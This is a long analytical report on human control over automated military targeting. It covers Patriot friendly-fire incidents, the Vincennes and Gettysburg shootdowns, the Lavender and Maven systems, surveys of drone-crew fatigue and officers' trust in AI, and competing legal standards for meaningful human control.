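Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the aircraft an electronic query, received no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

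The query was part of identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft answers with a code. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code was working, but the Tornado's had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit may not have displayed. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery didn't have them loaded.

The crew also had no good way to get a second opinion, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

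Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting looked dangerous because the screen showed a missile heading for them. The crew had a minute and the power to hold fire, but their control was incomplete because they had almost no evidence against the system's classification.

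Other people had made important choices long before that minute began. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement.

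### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, this added an approval step to a weapon that would otherwise fire unless someone vetoed it.

That step failed on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. A battery reported an Iraqi missile near Karbala, and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and decided that it was itself the target. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

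The officer directing the battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired immediately. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier. The officer nominally controlled the approval step, but either didn't know or didn't remember that the order would fire the weapon.

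Accounts differ on what the radars detected. Central Command's summary says that both batteries mistook White's jet for a missile, but does not explain how. Hawley says that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the jet nearby. If he is right and the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed.

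The crews could still have aborted the interceptors briefly after launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to White's father, less than ten seconds passed between his son seeing the launch and the missiles destroying the plane. An Army board nevertheless decided that the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch.

The table sorts the main faults in the two cases.

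| Kind of fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | failed IFF on the aircraft; missile criteria too broad | a false missile track, by Hawley's account |
| Procedural | weak rules for self-defence; missing IFF codes and communications equipment; flight routes that ignored Patriot positions | a "ready" order that also worked as an order to fire |
| Human | crew fired early, as the Army had trained them to | crews took each other's reports as confirmation; officer misjudged the effect of the order |

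### Why the crews trusted the software

The Army had reason to know about the risk. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but that the crews' training didn't cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air.

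Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. This is very close to the idea of de facto autonomy, but he attributes it to training rather than the number of targets. He had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he has some interest in presenting the accidents as predictable. But the Army's own board also criticised the training, and said Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

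Patriot's automation did well against missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the Iraqi missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board recommended more operator involvement but still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

After the second accident, the Air Force restored human approval by barring Patriot crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

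### USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's crew, whom Kahn and colleagues describe as "under extreme stress", rejected a correct classification from the Aegis combat system, whereas the Patriot crews had accepted a wrong one from theirs.

The US Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it was descending toward them. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

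The crew expected an attack, and this may have shaped what they thought they saw. Someone who misreads an altitude under pressure hasn't necessarily decided to distrust the computer. Calling the error algorithm aversion is still reasonable if the term covers any rejection of a correct output.

If the Vincennes crew had trusted their system, as Patriot crews were trained to do, they might not have shot down the airliner, but the same trust contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. Telling all crews to trust their systems more, or to trust them less, would therefore have prevented one of these accidents and made the other more likely. The Vincennes case also shows that an operator can have correct information and the authority to hold fire but lack the attention to use them.

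In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s in the Red Sea, hitting one after its crew had begun to eject and narrowly missing the other. Marine Corps Times (2025) reports that the investigation blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the captain had "low situational awareness". According to Task & Purpose, investigators also thought physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand what was happening.

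### Lavender in Gaza

Accident boards had access to the Patriot crews and their equipment, but the public has only conflicting accounts of Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to help find suspected militants. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that people sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

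The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues give a third account in a footnote, citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin. They consider the claim that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the software confidence levels that commanders accepted as enough for the military to treat someone as a target.

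The second and third accounts assign responsibility differently, but a low confidence threshold could also cause hurried reviews. Suppose a team has 100 hours to check a list of names. With a high threshold, the software produces 500 names, 5% of them wrong, and the team has 12 minutes to check each. With a lower threshold, it produces 4,000 names, 20% of them wrong, and the team has 90 seconds to check each. By choosing the lower threshold, the commander has raised the number of wrong names from 25 to 800 and left the team less time to catch each one.

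These numbers are invented, so they can't show which account of Lavender is correct. The military's rules may have required careful checks that some units skipped, or the officers may have described an unusual period. Settling the question would require the military's own records of the reviews.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media give a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Within a week, an initial US military assessment indicated that American forces were responsible, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

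The American campaign relied heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as a software platform that combines many data feeds, including one from software that recognises targets in images. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike in this single program in minutes, rather than hours or days. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which a unit of 20 people using Maven matched the targeting performance of a 2003 operation that needed more than 2,000.

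American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Reviewing each target could have taken longer than that, because many people worked in parallel and planners could prepare targets beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small" but gave no figure.

### How the school stayed on the target list

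The mistake began years before the strike. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in one compound. Images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 but used a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The Decoder reports that the military reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry.

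The targeting platform contained warnings that its information needed checking. CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

If this account is correct, the commanders had grounds to stop and the authority to do so. They may have been under great pressure, but the software still left them a choice. They also ignored a correct warning from a computer system, which resembles the Vincennes case more than automation bias.

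Semafor reports that people reviewing the target with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. An extra hour with the same outdated information would not have helped them much.

### The disputed role of AI

Semafor's sources blame the strike on the people who supplied Maven with old data. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer with no inside knowledge, told Military Times that it was "almost definitely" a strike on given coordinates and that AI wasn't the main problem.

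In September, Bloomberg reported a broader set of causes, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists them as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline is overstated, since AI was only one of several reported causes and the Pentagon hadn't published any finding. Outlook India reported the same month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

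Reports also differ on what the software did. The Decoder says Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account establishes whether AI proposed the school as a target.

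The claims about AI and human error are partly compatible, because software can work as designed and still help a military use old data faster than its staff can check it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing tasks. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, which suggests that software could be part of the remedy.

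The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. Central Command had received the investigation in April. In July, CNN reported that the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years. Until the findings are public, the account of who saw which warning depends mainly on anonymous sources.

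### What case reports can and cannot show

An investigation establishes the order of events and can show which safeguard failed. One well-documented case is also enough to disprove a general claim. The F/A-18 case, for example, shows that adding an approval step doesn't guarantee that the approver understands the effect of approving.

Investigations can't show how often human control fails, because investigators rarely examine false alarms that crews correctly rejected. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements in Iraq and hit friendly aircraft in two of them. That is 18% of the engagements, or about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights. Neither figure is the share of the software's mistakes that crews caught. That share would be 91% (20 of 22) if crews had correctly held fire in 20 other false alarms, and zero if there were no others.

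Some of these successes come to light by chance. The Gettysburg investigation found that the ship had also targeted a third friendly aircraft but hadn't fired at it. The decision not to fire became public because the ship had just shot down another plane. Lewis argues that militaries need to routinely assess the effects of operations involving AI, since otherwise they can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse. Records from these assessments would also help supply the missing rates if they included the strikes that reviewers stopped.

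Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge a decision. Hawley thinks hindsight explains why the Army board believed that the officer in the F/A-18 case should have aborted the missiles. A warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many on the screen. Armed forces often investigate themselves, so they may have reasons to favour some explanations or to publish none.

### The moral crumple zone

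Investigations also assign blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

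Nominal control makes this easy, because the named approver appears responsible for every strike.

In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, but Hawley thought it unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He traces their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did "not hold these young men responsible".

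The Tornado inquiry also found many kinds of causes, from the software's criteria to the flight routes. In an MIT thesis on the accident, McCarthy applied a method that examines each level of an organisation in turn, asking what people knew and why their actions made sense to them. This method makes it harder to blame only the operator, though an operator who had good information and enough time may still have made a bad decision.

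The commanders who reportedly bypassed the software's warnings could escape the blame they deserve for the Minab strike if officials attribute it to AI. If officials attribute it only to "human error", a junior analyst who never saw the 2019 note could take the blame instead.

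## Surveys and interviews with operators and officers

Investigators usually question operators after something has gone wrong. Researchers and journalists can also ask them how tired and busy they are on ordinary days, and how much they trust their machines. The answers are good evidence of how operators feel about their work, but weaker evidence of whether they would notice a wrong target.

### Fatigue among American drone crews

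The US Air Force's Predator and Reaper are armed drones that can stay in the air for 14 to 24 hours. Crews in the United States control them by satellite. Each aircraft has a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator supports them. Crew members therefore outnumber aircraft, the reverse of the group control that Ukraine is developing.

Wayne Chappelle, an Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues have surveyed the crews several times. The table's figures for 2010 and 2012 come from *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014), and the latest figures come from *Reassessment of Occupational Health* (Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues, 2017).

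| | 2010 | 2012 | 2017 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew members who answered | 670 | 1,094 | 1,161 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% | 40% |
| Worked more than 50 hours a week | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| Worked shifts | 43% on evenings or nights | 82% on evenings or nights | 80% on shift work of any kind |
| Reported high distress | about 20% | 11% | not reported |

In 2012, the crews named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress. Combat wasn't among the top answers. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely as others to report high distress, and so were those on evening or night shifts.

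The share of respondents reporting high distress fell by almost half between 2010 and 2012, even though many more respondents worked evenings or nights in 2012. Over the same period, the Air Force assigned psychologists to some units and made some shift schedules more predictable. But Chappelle and colleagues also replaced a paper survey handed out in person with an anonymous online one, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

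The 2017 report has the clearest figures on sleep. Of the crew members, 67% slept six hours or less before work, compared with 19% on days off. The difference suggests that the work schedule was the main cause of their short sleep. Some 54% had found commuting difficult because they thought they might fall asleep at the wheel.

About 60% of crew members didn't answer that survey, and the most tired may have been especially keen to respond or too busy to. But even if everyone who didn't answer slept more than six hours, the respondents who slept six hours or less would still make up about 27% of all crew members.

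*Air Force Criticized for Mismanaging Drone Program* (2014) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited Air Force studies in which over 57% of respondents worked more than 50 hours a week. One unit spent about 95% of its work hours on combat missions and 5% on training. Too little training can weaken human control because a crew may be unable to judge when its system is wrong, as the Patriot accidents showed.

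Smithsonian Magazine reports that some pilots would rather deploy to a war zone for six months than do three or more years of remote combat from home, because a deployment has a clear end.

In June 2020, GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that the Air Force still hadn't met its staffing goals. The Air Force wanted enough pilots and sensor operators by 2024 to give crews regular breaks from combat. The auditors held 14 focus groups with 105 people, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). The groups came from three bases, and the GAO says their answers can't be generalised to all crews.

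These figures are old, and later writers sometimes make them sound more alarming. *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, a 2026 study of drone operators in China, says that 46% to 48% of pilots of armed drones had "severe psychological manifestations". This claim probably comes from an American survey from around 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots in that survey had "high operational stress", a much milder finding.

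A Predator squadron changed its shift schedule after an earlier survey, but the change had almost no effect on fatigue. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Sleep, Perchance To Dream* reports that in another survey, in December 2006, nearly half of the squadron's surveyed crew members met a diagnostic threshold for daytime sleepiness.

### Boredom and long watches

Drone crews can also lose attention because too little is happening. Chappelle said in an interview quoted by TheBlaze (2011) that crews have to keep watching and listening closely, which "would be really tough to do when there's a lot of monotony".

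Suppose a sensor operator watches a house for a 12-hour shift, and a child walks into the yard for ten seconds, or one part in 4,320 of the shift. Paying close attention the rest of the time turns up nothing, so the operator can easily drift off just before the moment that should stop a strike.

A queue model would count this operator as almost entirely idle and able to handle more drones. Adding drones might well keep the operator alert, but it would make the busy moments worse if several needed attention at once. A cap on the number of drones per operator would not solve the problem of idleness, since the Predator crews were already below any likely cap.

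The review *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety* reports that lack of sleep substantially impairs attention, reaction time, memory and decision-making. However, Chappelle's surveys didn't record mistaken strikes or missed warnings. Chappelle and colleagues infer how people perform from how they feel when they write that it "stands to reason" that distress raises the risk of mishaps.

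Most crew members thought they were doing well. In *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper “drone” operators* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014), about 20% of 1,094 crew members reported high exhaustion, but only 3% felt ineffective at their work. Even if all of that 3% were also exhausted, about 85% of the exhausted crew members didn't feel ineffective. We can't tell from a questionnaire whether they were coping or were too tired to notice that they weren't.

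### Whether human oversight makes officers trust AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about military AI. The US military draws its generals and admirals from this group. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the full results. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article on the survey, states that the sample was nearly 100 officers and doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

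The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers change many features of a scenario at once to find out which ones affect people's answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- how much control humans had
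- how many civilians died
- how many American soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country used it

The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Human oversight raised average trust only modestly, from 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous to 0.68 when humans and software shared control. The gap is about a third of a point on the original five-point scale, and even the fully autonomous version scored above the midpoint. Trust fell further when full autonomy was combined with strikes, and one officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

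The officers trusted manually operated technology more than fully autonomous technology, but they trusted technology controlled jointly by a human and software even more. They seem to have wanted software to do part of the job.

The officers' trust depended more on results than on oversight. It was 0.31 lower when civilian deaths were highest than when they were lowest, a difference more than three times the effect of full autonomy. But the officers rated their trust after learning how many people had died, whereas an operator has to decide whether to trust a recommendation before anyone knows the outcome.

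Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The scenarios seem closer to decisions about using weapons, since they describe platforms, strikes and precision. He thinks the findings probably apply to battlefield decisions too, but acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The survey also didn't vary how many decisions an officer had to make or how quickly.

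*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a second experiment from the same month and colleges, which varied only whether AI helped with battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine provided oversight. Relative to a comparison group, trust in AI for strategic decisions was 10.5% lower with human oversight and 18.8% lower with machine oversight.

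For battlefield decisions, which are more directly relevant to remotely operated weapons, officers supported machine oversight more than any other arrangement, even though they didn't trust it to the same degree. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare their services are already planning. If so, an officer's approval of an AI weapon is weak evidence that the officer believes it works.

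Younger people seem more willing to trust AI. Lushenko extended the first experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and more readily accepted less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said the study found that cadets can be trained to trust machine-supervised battlefield AI about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. The two uses differ in the type of decision as well as in oversight, so the comparison doesn't establish whether human oversight raised the cadets' trust.

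Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers. They may understand the technology better or simply have stopped questioning it.

High stated trust also doesn't necessarily lead to careless use. In the aircraft identification experiment, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public. This is compatible with Lushenko's finding, because he compared the opinions of cadets and senior officers, while the experiment compared the decisions of cadets and civilians.

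### What Ukrainian drone crews say about their work

Ukrainian operators have described much more intense work, but they seldom give the numbers needed to measure it. Oleksandr Vovchenko, a squad commander who drops explosives from a small Mavic drone, had 700 confirmed hits in two and a half years, according to Hromadske, or about three hits every four days. That average leaves out flights that missed or found nothing, and some days were surely far busier than others.

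Crews that fly one-way attack drones can work at a faster pace. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, each Russian team launches about 25 FPV drones a day. Over a 12-hour shift, that is about one launch every 29 minutes. If each flight took 15 minutes, the team would spend more than six hours a day flying.

In the same article, a Ukrainian commander called Saint described a shortage of drones rather than pilots. "If you gave me 10 more fireteams today, I wouldn't have drones for them," he said. Commanders have an interest in asking for more equipment, but his account complicates the claim that Ukraine needs group control, in which each pilot controls several drones, because it lacks pilots.

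Several accounts describe people sharing the work on a single drone. *Inside the Lives of Ukraine’s Tired, Determined Drone Pilots* (Laichter, 2025) follows a reconnaissance crew of a pilot, a navigator and a technician in January 2025. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes a commander called Pip watching a pilot's live video as a drone bombed a Russian soldier. Pip and the pilot could both see the target, which looks like effective control. Pip said his unit did this "every day, nonstop".

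Much of the exhaustion comes from outside the control station. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne reported for the Pulitzer Center that by the end of 2025, FPV crews were setting out almost a day before their shift because the journey had become so dangerous. A pilot may so be tired before the first flight. For *In war you can’t start over*, Ward interviewed three servicewomen, including Kateryna Avdieieva, a drone operator and sergeant in Ukraine's 154th brigade. The women described having to make decisions in seconds while Russian forces hunted them.

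Other pilots sound much less troubled. A reporter for Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* asked operators how they felt about the people they had killed and how they slept, and all of them said they slept fine. The question was mainly about conscience, so the answers don't rule out fatigue, and the newspaper had chosen some of Ukraine's most successful pilots.

Inexperience may add to the strain. In *The more accurately I hit, the greater my motivation to keep working* (ArmyInform, 2026), a pilot called Ukho says he was selected for drone training after saying he had played a lot on a PlayStation. On his first combat missions, he spent three days as his crew's third pilot, then gradually rose to crew commander. ArmyInform is a military outlet with an interest in encouraging recruits, so it is unlikely to give much coverage to pilots who couldn't cope.

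Wartime journalists depend on the army for access to crews, and can't interview crew members who have been killed. No one seems to have published figures on how many video feeds a typical Ukrainian operator watches, or how often operators reject a target that software has suggested.

### Testimony compared with experiments and target volumes

The pilots' accounts fit the fan-out models fairly well. A person flying drones by hand can manage about one at a time, and most of the pilots describe doing that. They may be exhausted and frightened, but they usually have one picture to watch and one target to judge.

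The overload that the queue models predict would fall on the analysts and commanders who work through lists of detections, rather than on pilots. At its maximum rate, the Avengers platform produces about 1,700 detections a day, while Vovchenko averaged less than one confirmed hit a day. Analysts and commanders are the people most likely to approve targets without checking them properly, but interviews with pilots can't establish whether they do.

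Operators also can't report mistakes they never noticed. Participants in the armed-drone simulation often overlooked drones that needed their attention, and the Fort Campbell commander who was overloaded more often didn't remember being too overloaded to perform. If weapon operators are similar, they will underestimate how often they lose control. Operators' accounts can also overstate the problem, because crews who want more staff have a reason to emphasise how tired they are.

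Officers' statements about trust are also a poor guide to what they would do under pressure. Holbrook's participants usually deferred to the robot when it disagreed with them, although they knew the decision was theirs. An officer who sincerely opposes letting AI make the final decision might do the same with a blurred image and ten seconds to choose. The officer might also resist, since Holbrook's participants were not soldiers and nobody has tested Lushenko's officers this way.

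Michael Carey makes the broadest claim based on testimony in an essay for the Lieber Institute, where he writes that operators in Ukraine "report engagement tempos that exceed what they can meaningfully review". He names no operator and gives no figures, and he uses the claim to argue for giving machines more authority. The claim is plausible for someone checking a long list of detections, but a pilot flying one drone seems more likely to lose control because of a lost link or a sleepless night than because of too many targets.

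## What the proposed standards of human control require

How much control operators should have is a matter for law and policy, and governments have discussed it at the United Nations since 2013 without agreeing on a standard. Many favour "meaningful human control", while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither term has an agreed definition.

The wording of a standard matters when operators are overloaded, because an operator who approves every strike without reviewing it can satisfy a rule that requires only a human decision.

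### The origins of "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it asked the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks. The group is named after the article in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

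Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the two premises of the group's case in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that hardly anyone would accept a weapon that applies force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. So the campaigners chose the word "meaningful" partly to rule out nominal control.

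Roff and Moyes think control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The user also needs accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings, and must be able to judge and intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable. They want these conditions to hold for each attack, so the definition of "attack" matters. If a commander could call an hour of bombing a single attack, one decision at the start would cover every strike in it. Roff and Moyes therefore resist defining the word that broadly.

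The standard Horowitz and Scharre propose in the companion CNAS paper, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), is easier to meet. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and to know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires proper testing and training. Horowitz and Scharre based these conditions on how people use existing weapons, because a definition that ruled out long-accepted weapons would be of little use. A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch could meet their conditions, but would be less likely to meet Roff and Moyes's requirement for timely intervention.

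The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract version in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. For example, if an ambulance stops beside the target and that is a good reason not to strike, the strike should not happen. Their second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the results.

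Neither condition requires an operator to approve anything. A weapon could meet both with no one watching it, provided it reliably held fire near ambulances and its commander understood its limits. Even with a human approver, it could fail if the approver's decisions didn't respond to what was happening on the ground.

### The Red Cross position

In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning the use of autonomous weapons against people.

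It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. They should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. States should also restrict how long each weapon operates, over how large an area and on what scale. People need to be able to supervise the weapon effectively and switch it off in time.

These limits are easier to check than whether someone made a "meaningful" decision. An inspector can read the permitted area and duration in a mission plan without knowing what the operator was thinking. But the limits apply to autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross defines as weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. A system that waits for a person to press "approve" may fall outside that definition, even if the person gives the decision little thought.

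### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate".

The directive defines types of weapon more precisely. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them and steer the weapon on its final approach, as long as the operator still decides which targets to select. An FPV drone whose pilot locks on to a truck is therefore semi-autonomous. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous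 if Ukraine's account of its software is right.

The distinction matters in practice because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or mass attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

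Several of the directive's other rules are relevant to overload. Operators must have displays they can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement, and must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. But the directive sets no maximum number of weapons per operator and no minimum time for a decision.

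The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapon would not select new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 version has no separate rule for this, but its definitions lead to much the same result, because a weapon intended to choose new targets after losing its link would no longer be semi-autonomous and would normally need senior review.

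Under another rule in the 2023 version, a weapon must break off an attack or get more input from the operator if it can't finish within the time and area its commander intended. But a weapon that stays within those limits may continue without a link to the operator, even if a bus has stopped beside the target.

### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

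The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". A drone doesn't meet that definition while its link is down, so a new directive that applied this definition strictly to weapons would restrict terminal guidance more than the current one does. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that this is intended.

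Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and said it didn't radically change the 2012 policy. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

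Pentagon officials also still cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that the directive doesn't contain. One did so in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report on the coming update.

Congress may write part of the standard into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve, according to NOTUS. The House version is narrower and would require the Pentagon to update its directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

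### American opposition to fixed formulas

The United States left "appropriate" undefined on purpose. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an essay in Just Security, cites a 2016 American statement to the UN that the right level of human judgement changes with the weapon's operating environment.

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe three arguments that American diplomats make repeatedly. The first is that the law of war already requires human judgement. Commanders have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. The second is that a fixed standard would hold back American forces while their adversaries ignored it. The third is that people remain accountable anyway, from those who approve a weapon to those who use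 it.

Mako and Al-Thani illustrate the case for flexibility with two weapons. A system defending against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition searching for targets in a city. A single rule for both could be so strict that it makes the defensive system useless, or so loose that it does little to protect people in the city.

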